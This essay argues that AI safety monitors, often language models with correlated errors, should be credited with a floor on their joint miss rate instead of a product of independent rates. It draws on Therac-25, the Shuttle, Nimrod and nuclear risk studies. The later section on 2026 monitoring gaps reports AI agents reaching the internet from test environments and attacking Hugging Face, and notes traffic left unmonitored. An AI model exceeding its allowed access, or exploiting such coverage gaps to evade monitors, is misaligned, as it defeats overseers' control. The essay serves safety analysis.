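Many AI monitors are themselves language models, and models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they had different designs and came from different companies.

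A joint miss rate depends on something else, namely how often both models are wrong at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, when independence would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they err on exactly the same items. For k models with average correlation ρ, the number of independent models that would provide as much information is

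k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

which is 2.2 for these nine. It could not exceed 2.6 however many similar models Kohli added. Some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested stronger models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each judged which reply was better in 400 pairs. They were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Among the frontier models in the study, those from different companies shared about as many errors as those from the same company. Using a second monitor from a different company is therefore weak evidence that the two monitors' errors are independent.

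The ratio of 7.7 would be a poor guide to monitors with lower error rates. When each model is wrong 8% of the time, two models cannot err together more than about 12 times as often as independence predicts. With miss rates of 1%, the limit is 100 times. A correlation is easier to carry over, because

joint miss rate = p² + ρp(1 − p)

for two monitors that each miss a share p.

| Correlation of errors | Models that showed it | Joint miss rate if each monitor misses 1% |
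|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (independence) | 0.01% |
| 0.07 | A frontier model and a smaller open-weight one (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.08% |
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from five open-weight models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.22% |
| 0.39 | Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.40% |
| 0.56 | Three frontier models (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56% |

The last column is an extrapolation, because none of these models was being used to detect harmful actions and their error rates were between 7% and about 40%. The correlation might be lower for monitors that miss only 1%, or higher if the remaining misses are a small set of very hard cases. But given these measurements, there is little reason to start by assuming a correlation of zero.

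Studies of other tasks also suggest that models' errors are not independent. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions raised the average share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if errors were independent. When all the solutions came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%). All 15 were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If their errors had been independent, that would have happened on about 0.003% of the questions even if each model had been right only half the time.

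### Evidence for partial independence

The most direct evidence comes from running both monitors on the same cases. Suppose the first monitor misses 20 of 2,000 planted cases and the second misses six of those 20. The joint miss rate is 0.3%, with a 95% upper bound of about 0.6%. The company can use that bound without assuming that the monitors' misses are independent, but only for cases like the planted ones.

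For other cases, it needs reasons to think that the monitors have different weaknesses. Eckhardt and Lee's formula assumes that both monitors come from the same pool. If the company builds them by different methods, the variance is replaced by the covariance of their difficulties, which can be negative. For example, if one monitor misses half of a certain 2% of attempts and the other misses half of a different 2%, each misses 1% but they never miss the same attempt. A model that reads the agent's transcript and a program that checks network records might come closer to this than two models that read the same transcript. Small differences are unlikely to be enough. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how people develop software would do little to prevent correlated failures.

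Differences between language models can be measured too. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected open-ended answers from 38 models and measured how much better two models' answers compress together than separately, which indicates shared patterns. They also compared the models' errors on ten unrelated benchmarks. The most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs (0.086 against 0.167). This supports a claim of partial independence, but even the most different pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

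A less accurate second monitor may be the better choice if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss 1%, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.56, have a joint miss rate of 0.56%. Replacing one of them with a monitor that misses 10%, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the other's, lowers the joint miss rate to 0.31%. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, adding five open-weight models to six frontier models raised the amount of independent information from the equivalent of 1.9 models to 3.8.

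Improving both monitors with the same tests can make them less independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off between the reliability of each software version and the diversity of the set. Suppose each monitor misses 1% of attempts, and a tenth of those misses have a cause that affects both monitors. If tuning removes most of the other misses but none of the shared ones, each monitor's miss rate might fall to 0.2%, while the share of attempts that both miss would only fall from 0.11% to 0.10%. A company that squared the new miss rate would claim that both miss 0.0004% of attempts, which is 250 times too low.

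### A floor instead of a product

Instead of multiplying the monitors' miss rates, the company can set a floor, the lowest joint miss rate its safety case will use, however many monitors it adds. Regulators in some industries similarly limit the reliability that operators may claim.

Every real set of safeguards has such a floor, because the joint miss rate cannot be lower than the probability of any one event that defeats them all. If 0.1% of serious attempts reach no monitor because the logging system is down, adding monitors that depend on those logs cannot bring the joint rate below 0.1%. These shared failures are easier to study than independence. The company can check how often its logs were incomplete, or whether one faulty setting could switch off several monitors. For a time, about 10% of OpenAI's Codex traffic may have gone unreviewed. If so, the floor for safeguards that all relied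 on that review would have been about 10% during that period.

An error in a floor also distorts the calculated risk less than wrongly assuming that safeguards fail independently. If the company sets the floor at 0.5% and the true joint miss rate is 1%, the calculated risk is too low by a factor of two. If it instead multiplies the miss rates of four safeguards that each miss 10%, it gets 0.01%, but the true rate could be as high as 10%, or 1,000 times higher. Reviewers can also challenge one floor more easily than a series of assumptions about how each pair of safeguards might fail together.

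The floor is still an unvalidated estimate, and the company could set it too low. Like other pessimistic values, it is also a poor guide to which safeguards to buy. The company should choose safeguards using its best estimates of how much each new monitor's misses overlap with those of the other monitors.

With a floor of 0.5%, the yearly risk in the coding-agent example is 1 in 40,000, well within the target of 1 in 1,000. One monitor would be enough to meet that target, so the company doesn't need to claim independence. If the target were 1 in 100,000, the joint miss rate could be at most 0.2%. The product of 0.01% would meet this target but the 0.5% floor would not, so approval would depend entirely on the claim of independence. To justify a lower floor, the company would have to look for shared causes of failure and remove them, for instance by giving each monitor its own record of the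 agent's actions. Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers already work this way. They study how redundant parts could fail together and change the design, instead of relying on chance to make the parts different.

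## How earlier estimates compared with later events

Engineers in medicine, spaceflight, military aviation and nuclear power have relied for decades on unvalidated estimates like the floor on a joint miss rate. In several cases, later events showed how accurate their estimates were.

### The Therac-25 fault tree

The Therac-25, built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated cancer with either an electron beam or X-rays. Producing X-rays required a beam current about 100 times greater than electron treatment did, so a patient would receive a massive overdose if the machine fired that beam without the right equipment in its path. The previous model had mechanical interlocks to prevent this, but AECL replaced many of them with software checks in the Therac-25.

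In March 1983, AECL assessed the Therac-25 with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, report that AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the computer selecting the wrong energy and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to it selecting the wrong mode, without justifying either figure. AECL left out any remaining programming errors, arguing that extensive testing had reduced them, so the two figures seem to cover only faults in the computer's hardware.

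Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses from the eleven machines. In one accident, a patient at a clinic in Tyler, Texas, received an estimated 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of 180 and died five months later. The operator had typed "x" for X-rays, noticed the mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The sensors saturated during the overdose, so the display showed too low a dose, and the operator pressed the key to continue.

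According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, the software had worked tens of thousands of times before it first overdosed anyone. Even if the machines had given 100,000 treatments in all, six overdoses would be about 1 in 17,000, some 15,000 times the figure of 4 × 10⁻⁹. The comparison is rough because that figure has no stated unit. The figure may have been accurate for hardware faults, but it rested on the mistaken premise that no other faults needed counting. AECL's quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even 2,700 hours without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 900 hours.

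AECL made a second unsupported calculation after an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985. Its engineers blamed a small switch, although they could not reproduce the fault. After changing the switch, they claimed that safety had improved by five orders of magnitude. Leveson suspects that AECL got this figure by multiplying the switch's probability of failure by those of other interlocks, as if the failures were independent. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose, AECL cited the figure as evidence that its machine could not be responsible, but four of the six overdoses happened after the change.

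An older model, the Therac-20, had the programming error that caused the Tyler accidents, but its hardware interlocks prevented any injuries. In a later analysis, AECL assumed a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour for every kind of software failure, which *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* compares to assuming one failure rate for every part of a car. Where a code inspection could not give high confidence, AECL also added interlocks that, like the Therac-20's, worked without the computer, so patients' safety depended less on the assumed rate.

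### Two estimates for the Space Shuttle

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the Space Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among NASA's managers. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

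The higher estimates had some basis in records. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and perhaps slightly below 1 in 100 with special care. These rates were per rocket, and each Shuttle had two. NASA officials objected that the records came from uncrewed rockets. They wrote that the probability of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. If they meant that it ought to be, they had used a target as an estimate.

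NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, that chance would have been about one in a million. The engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was much closer, but probably also too low for the early flights. A retrospective NASA analysis put the risk at about 1 in 10 for those flights and about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

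The managers also assumed that if a flight returned safely, its defects were tolerable. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster joints on earlier flights. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not expected any erosion, so the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the joint. Officials also had a mathematical model of the erosion, a curve fitted to data that scattered by a factor of two in each direction.

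NASA reasoned the same way before it lost Columbia, whose wing had been damaged by a piece of insulating foam. Investigators found evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which they had usable images. NASA had come to treat foam loss as a maintenance problem because the crews of earlier flights that lost foam had all returned.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. A recent safety case had declared the aircraft safe. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined that safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

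The estimate for RAF Nimrod XV230 was a word instead of a number. Army Technology reports that the leader of the hazard analysis team told the inquest they had graded an explosion in that part of the aircraft "improbable". He thought they should have graded it higher, which would have required further action. According to the review's summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft was in both groups.

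The assessors had assumed from the start that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying must be safe. Thirty years without such a fire gives a 95% upper bound of about one fire every ten years for the whole fleet, which is far from "improbable". Even that bound applies only if conditions stay the same, and *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes an ageing fleet that the RAF was using more heavily and kept in service beyond its planned retirement.

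There had also been warnings before the accident. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had caused no alarm. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 as a missed warning. Leaks continued after the accident, and by 2008 the count had passed 300, according to *Nimrod fuel leaks exceed 300 mark* (2008), published online by Irwin Mitchell, the solicitors who represented the families. An earlier count of 111 had covered only leaks from tanks inside the fuselage.

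A single loss does not prove the grade wrong, since improbable events sometimes happen. The unfinished hazard assessments are better evidence against it, and a reviewer could have found them before the fire. Nobody at the base that operated the Nimrods had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) did better. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led it for the US government. His team examined two American power reactors, listed the faults that could start an accident, and used event trees to work out what would follow if each safety system worked or failed. They estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year.

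The team had little data on how often safety systems fail together, so in some cases they took the geometric mean of the joint failure rates under full independence and complete dependence. For two monitors that each miss 1% of attempts, those rates are 0.01% and 1%, so the estimated joint miss rate would be 0.1%. The beta-factor model gives about the same result with β at 10%, but using a geometric mean is no easier to justify than choosing a value for β.

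In 1978, a group under the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group praised the study's use of event trees and fault trees and recommended that the commission use them more. But they could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought its margins of error were "greatly understated". In January 1979, the commission announced that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable.

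Two months later, about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open, a light in the control room led the operators to think it had closed, and they cut back the emergency cooling. The accident supported the Rasmussen team's conclusion that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which designers and regulators had concentrated on. It also released very little radiation, in line with the team's view that most core melts would harm few people. But the team had paid far more attention to operators who fail to act than to operators who misread the situation and turn off a working safety system.

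The table compares the estimate of 1 in 20,000 with the record of power reactors since then. The reactor-years are rounded.

| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents with severe core damage | Number expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, up to Three Mile Island | 500 | 1 | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| United States, up to 2026 | 5,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 22% |
| World, up to 2026 | 20,000 | 3 | 1 | 8% |

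The study looks worst in the first row, where the count ends just after an accident. Ending there would make almost any estimate look too low. The full American record is compatible with the study's estimate, but also with a rate of 1 in 1,000, so it does little to confirm the study.

The three accidents in the worldwide record are Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. Cores melted in three reactors at Fukushima, so the rate is about 1 in 6,700 reactor-years counting accidents, or 1 in 4,000 counting reactors. These rates are three to five times the study's estimate, a small error compared with those for the Therac-25 and the Shuttle. Adding partial melts in early reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise them further. But the record also includes designs that Rasmussen's team did not study, such as Chernobyl's, and American operators made many changes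 after Three Mile Island.

Rasmussen's team had judged that earthquakes, floods and other outside events added little to the risk. At Fukushima, a tsunami cut off power for emergency cooling at several reactors at once. The study's estimate was within a factor of about five even though its premise about outside events was wrong, so a fairly accurate total does not show that every part of an argument is sound.

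### What a list of disasters leaves out

The Therac-25, the Shuttle and the Nimrod are well known because people died. Choosing cases this way exaggerates how often estimates are wrong. Suppose 1,000 systems each have a true risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, and each safety case states it correctly. On average, three would still have an accident within 30 years. Investigators would probably find mistakes in those three safety cases, because most long documents contain some, and nobody would look as hard at the other 997.

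An accident is strong evidence against an estimate only if the outcome was very improbable under that estimate. That is true of six overdoses from eleven machines and of two losses in 135 flights. It is much less clear for one fire in a fleet that had flown for 30 years.

Studying disasters also misses bad estimates that did not lead to one. Feynman collected separate estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail. In 135 flights, no Shuttle was lost because of its main engines.

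| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of no such failure in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 | 98.7% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 | 64% |
| An independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 | 26% or 7% |

The independent engineer may have been too pessimistic, although NASA also improved the engines over the years. The managers' figure of 1 in 100,000 is consistent with the engines' clean record, but so is any figure below about 1 in 1,000. The managers gave the same figure for the engines as for the whole Shuttle, and the engines' record is no reason to trust how they arrived at it.

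A fair test would collect every estimate an industry made in a given period, including those for systems that never failed, and compare the number of failures predicted with the number that happened. If 1,000 systems each had a claimed failure rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, even one failure in the first decade would be surprising, and three would show that at least some of the claimed rates were far too low. Safety cases are often confidential and their claims take different forms, so these estimates are hard to collect and compare.

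### Teams that assessed the same plant

Benchmark exercises test risk estimates without waiting for an accident, by having several teams assess the same plant separately and comparing their answers. In the ASSURANCE project, seven European teams assessed an ammonia storage facility (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, 2002). In the worst cases, their estimates of how often the same accident would happen differed by several orders of magnitude. The teams had made different assumptions and used different sources of failure data. About ten years earlier, an exercise with eleven teams, also on ammonia, had produced a similarly wide spread.

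The spread between estimates sets a minimum for the largest error. If two teams differ by a factor of 1,000, at least one of them must be wrong by a factor of about 32 or more, because 32 × 32 is about 1,000. Close agreement would not show that the teams were right, since they might all have used the same handbook. A company with a monitor could run a similar exercise cheaply by giving three outside groups the same test results and system description, and asking each to estimate the miss rate in serious attempts. If they answered 0.5%, 4% and 30%, the company would know that the 1% in its own safety case depended heavily on who had written the case.

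Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway compared predictions with outcomes. Thirteen teams predicted how likely operators were to fail at certain tasks in simulated reactor emergencies, and 14 crews then attempted the tasks. The teams often gave very different probabilities for the same task, even when they used the same method. The crews' results could show which tasks were hardest but could not confirm small probabilities, because even if all 14 crews succeed at a task, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 19%.

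Reviews of the wider literature have not found much more support for quantitative risk assessment. In *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball*, Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014) concluded that there is too little evidence that the method in general is fit for its purpose. They added that blaming bad results on poor practice, as its defenders often do, is useful only if people can recognise poor practice in advance. In *Validity and Validation of Safety-Related Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2017), Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers found little agreement even on what validating such an analysis would involve.

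These reviews are evidence against treating the final number as a measurement, but the analyses can still be useful. Rasmussen's team correctly identified the importance of small leaks even though its probability estimates were uncertain, and an analyst can use a fault tree to find a weak point without knowing exactly how weak it is.

### Monitoring gaps in 2026

AI developers have a much shorter record, but some of it resembles the Therac-25 analysis, whose figures left out the part that failed. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors in the evaluations where its agents began their attack on Hugging Face. The miss rate there was therefore 100%, however well the monitors had done in tests. OpenAI's later replay of the incident concerned monitors that were switched on.

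A monitor's miss rate on the actions it reads does not account for coverage, the share of serious attempts that happen where the monitor is running and reading. Coverage is easy to measure as a share of traffic, but serious attempts may be concentrated in the traffic the monitor does not read. Suppose the company with the coding agent monitors 95% of its traffic, and half of all serious attempts occur in the other 5%. If the monitor misses 1% of the attempts it reads, the overall miss rate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.99, or 50.5%. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 20,000, and the company fails to meet its target of 1 in 1,000.

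Such a concentration is plausible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models were working under reduced safeguards in these evaluations, where their task was to find and exploit security flaws. A developer might also decide that an isolated environment needs no monitor. If the isolation then fails, there is no monitor when one is needed, so multiplying the two failure probabilities would be wrong.

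After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta admitted to incidents of their own, according to ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Anthropic did not know that some of its past evaluations had given its models unintended internet access until it reviewed them. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that the misconfigured evaluations dated back to April. A count of known incidents made in June would therefore have been too low, and a safety argument based on a lack of incidents would have looked stronger than it was. A developer can guard against this by testing from inside each environment whether the internet is reachable.

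According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic's models caused, and that led the company to change its risk rating, all occurred in traffic of which the monitor read 0.2%. At that rate, a monitor that sampled each action separately would have only an 18% chance of reading at least one of 100 harmful actions, however accurate it was.

For eleven months, a fault left some of Anthropic's traffic without biological safeguards. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged, so the lack of flags was not evidence that there had been no misuse. About 50,000 people had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse in the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own red-teaming. This is reassuring,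 but the search's miss rate was also unknown.

### Learning from near misses

Analysts can correct an estimate before a disaster by counting the events that came close to one. Lewis's group recommended this for nuclear power, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began a programme to study precursors, which are events that completed part of the path to core damage. For each precursor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have gone on to damage the core, given the safeguards that were still working. They add up these probabilities and divide the total by the reactor-years in which the events occurred.

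Minarick and Kukielka published the first results in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They selected 169 precursors from about 19,400 event reports for 1969 to 1979 and estimated a rate of severe core damage between 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year. That is 34 to 90 times the estimate by Rasmussen's team. A few events, including Three Mile Island, accounted for most of the estimated rate. The nuclear industry's own institute reviewed the same events and arrived at a much lower figure. The two estimates differed because analysts still had to judge how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Later experience also suggests that the first results were too high for the following years, though operators had made improvements by then.

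In September 1977, 18 months before the Three Mile Island accident, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. The operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling, but the plant was running at only 9% power, and they closed off the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could uncover a core, but the warning did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

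Records of near misses could also have changed the estimate for Challenger. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) used seal damage on the 23 earlier flights with data to predict how the joints would behave at 31°F, the temperature at launch. They calculated a probability of at least 13% that a joint would fail catastrophically, compared with about 2% at 60°F. They knew from the investigation to examine temperature, and the 13% is an extrapolation because no earlier launch had been nearly as cold. But either figure would have been hard to reconcile with the estimate of 1 in 100,000.

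OpenAI also had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team saw models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the company had missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws. If a safety case had assumed that the isolation would hold, the events of May would have shown that assumption to be false more than a month before the breach.

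The nuclear calculation works for the coding agent as well. Suppose fifty companies run the same agent for a year and pool their records. The figures in the safety case imply 2.5 serious attempts, 0.025 misses and 0.0025 cases of grave harm. The records show four serious attempts. The monitor flagged three, and each of these had a 0.01 × 0.10 chance of ending in grave harm if one treats the monitor's success as luck. It missed the fourth because it never read the action, and backups limited the damage. That attempt had a 10% chance of ending in grave harm. The estimated risk per company is then

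(3 × 0.001 + 0.10) ÷ 50 = 0.0021, or about 1 in 490 a year.

The new figure is about 40 times the original estimate and above the target, although nobody has suffered grave harm. It is very uncertain because nearly all of it comes from one event. But if the miss rate were 1%, the fifty companies would have had only a 2.5% chance of seeing any miss. They saw four attempts where 2.5 were expected, which is unremarkable, so they should look for the error in the monitor's coverage rather than in the assumed rate of attempts.

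The calculation still depends on the unvalidated 10% figure and on someone noticing the fourth attempt. If the agent had copied data instead of deleting it, the companies might have recorded only three attempts, all caught, and taken them as evidence that the monitor worked.

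## When regulators and developers accept an unvalidated number

Fifty companies would need a year to collect such records, but each has to decide whether to run the agent before then. Regulators in older industries have faced the same problem with computer-based safety systems, and their rules differ. British nuclear inspectors limit how reliable an operator may claim such a system to be. Aviation authorities do not accept any claimed failure rate for software. The main international standard for safety electronics ties ranges of failure rates to lists of engineering methods. The American nuclear regulator weighs risk estimates alongside other tests. The rules for AI are newer and much looser than these.

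### A limit on the claim

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation judge safety cases against its *Safety Assessment Principles*. Where one cause could disable a whole group of safeguards, operators should generally claim no better than one failure in 100,000 demands, which the regulator judges to be "the best limit that could reasonably be supported for a simple system". Complex or novel systems may need a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000. For a single computer-based system, the usual limit is 1 in 10,000, and the British regulator and several foreign ones have agreed in a common position that stronger claims "shall be treated with extreme caution".

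These limits are guidance, so an operator may argue for a better figure, but inspectors will expect unusually good evidence. The limits roughly match what testing can support. To show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, engineers need about 30,000 representative demands without a failure, which they can simulate. An operator also has to justify a claim within the limit. For computer-based systems, inspectors look for high-quality development and an examination by people who did not build the system.

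The main British precedent is Sizewell B, where the regulators accepted a claim that the software would fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands, instead of the disputed 1 in 10,000. Supporting the weaker claim takes about 3,000 failure-free demands instead of 30,000. The plant also had a backup without software and no longer depended on the stronger figure, so the regulators did not have to settle the dispute over it. British regulators took a similar approach in 2009, when they objected to how heavily the design of a new reactor, the EPR, relied on computer-based systems. The designers lowered their reliability claims and added a backup without computers.

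### Software without a failure rate

European certification rules for large passenger aircraft require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", and no single failure may cause one. The American rule is almost the same. In official guidance, "extremely improbable" means a probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure is partly a guess. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gives 10⁻⁹ for each.

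Engineers can calculate whether pumps and sensors meet such a target, but they don't calculate a rate for software. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, developing a program to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard instead sets objectives for planning, design, review and testing. Software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet 71 objectives, and people other than the developers have to check 30 of them.

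AECL also left programming errors out of its fault tree for the Therac-25. An aircraft maker has to justify that omission with years of documented work, whereas AECL relied on its own testing. But aviation's rule still depends on judgements that nobody has validated, such as how severe a failure would be. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's flight-control software as less than catastrophic, partly because it assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. Its simulator tests did not reproduce all the warnings pilots would face at once. The software did what its specification required in both the 2018 and 2019 crashes, which killed 346 people.

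### Failure rates tied to methods

IEC 61508, the international standard that contains the beta-factor checklist, sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if in constant use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
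| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

For random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out, engineers calculate the rate from component data. For software faults, they follow tables that mark each method as recommended, highly recommended or not recommended at each level. For example, the standard recommends a mathematical specification of the software at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. An engineer who omits a highly recommended method has to justify the omission.

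A miss rate of 1% lies on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2, the two least demanding levels, so it is a modest claim by industrial standards. But the methods require engineers to specify what the software should do, and nobody can write a complete specification for a monitor that judges whether an AI agent's actions are harmful. There is also little evidence that software built with the methods for a given level fails at the rates listed for that level. Because nobody can check the failure rate, the standard relies on a procedure that an auditor can check and on the assumption that following it produces software with the required rate.

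IEC 61511, a related standard for process plants such as refineries, also limits what operators may claim. If an ordinary control system doubles as a safeguard but was not built to safety standards, the operator may assume that it reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, however well it has performed.

### Risk estimates beside other tests

In 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped treating the Reactor Safety Study's overall estimate as reliable, but it did not abandon risk estimates. Its 1995 policy statement supports using them in a manner that "complements the NRC's deterministic approach", which requires plants to withstand a fixed list of accidents, however unlikely. The statement also supports defence in depth, the use of several safeguards so that safety does not depend on one.

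Under the commission's Regulatory Guide 1.174, an operator who wants to change a licensed plant must comply with existing rules, preserve defence in depth, keep sufficient safety margins, increase the risk only slightly and monitor the effects of the change. A very low calculated risk does not make up for failing one of the other requirements. The guide treats an increase of less than 10⁻⁶ a year in the chance of core damage as very small, and allows an increase of up to 10⁻⁵ a year if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴ a year.

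Estimating a change in risk is also safer than estimating the total. An accident the analysts forgot adds the same amount to the risk before and after a modification, so it does not affect the difference. This fails if the modification makes the forgotten accident more likely, which is one reason to keep the other tests.

### Rules for AI

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance. Providers who sign it estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative", so a rating such as "moderate" is enough.

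Signatories also define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities, and safeguards that someone gets around or switches off. The Code also mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments, which would be a good basis for a margin, but no one has kept the records. It requires the margin to be appropriate but gives no figure. Signatories also have to tell regulators what foreseeable conditions would invalidate their reasons for accepting the risk.

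California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. It sets no maximum probability for a catastrophic risk and does not require developers to estimate the probability. It defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers have to report serious incidents and publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, which capability thresholds they use and how they involve outside assessors. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has broadly similar requirements.

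California also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could break this rule by publishing an invented miss rate as if it were a measurement. The rule might encourage cautious lawyers to replace numbers with words such as "low", which are harder to prove false.

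OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. OpenAI uses one process for both. The process covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use, for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. The standard of acceptance comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, under which the company does not deploy a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. OpenAI's leaders decide what is sufficient, with advice from an internal safety group and oversight by a board committee.

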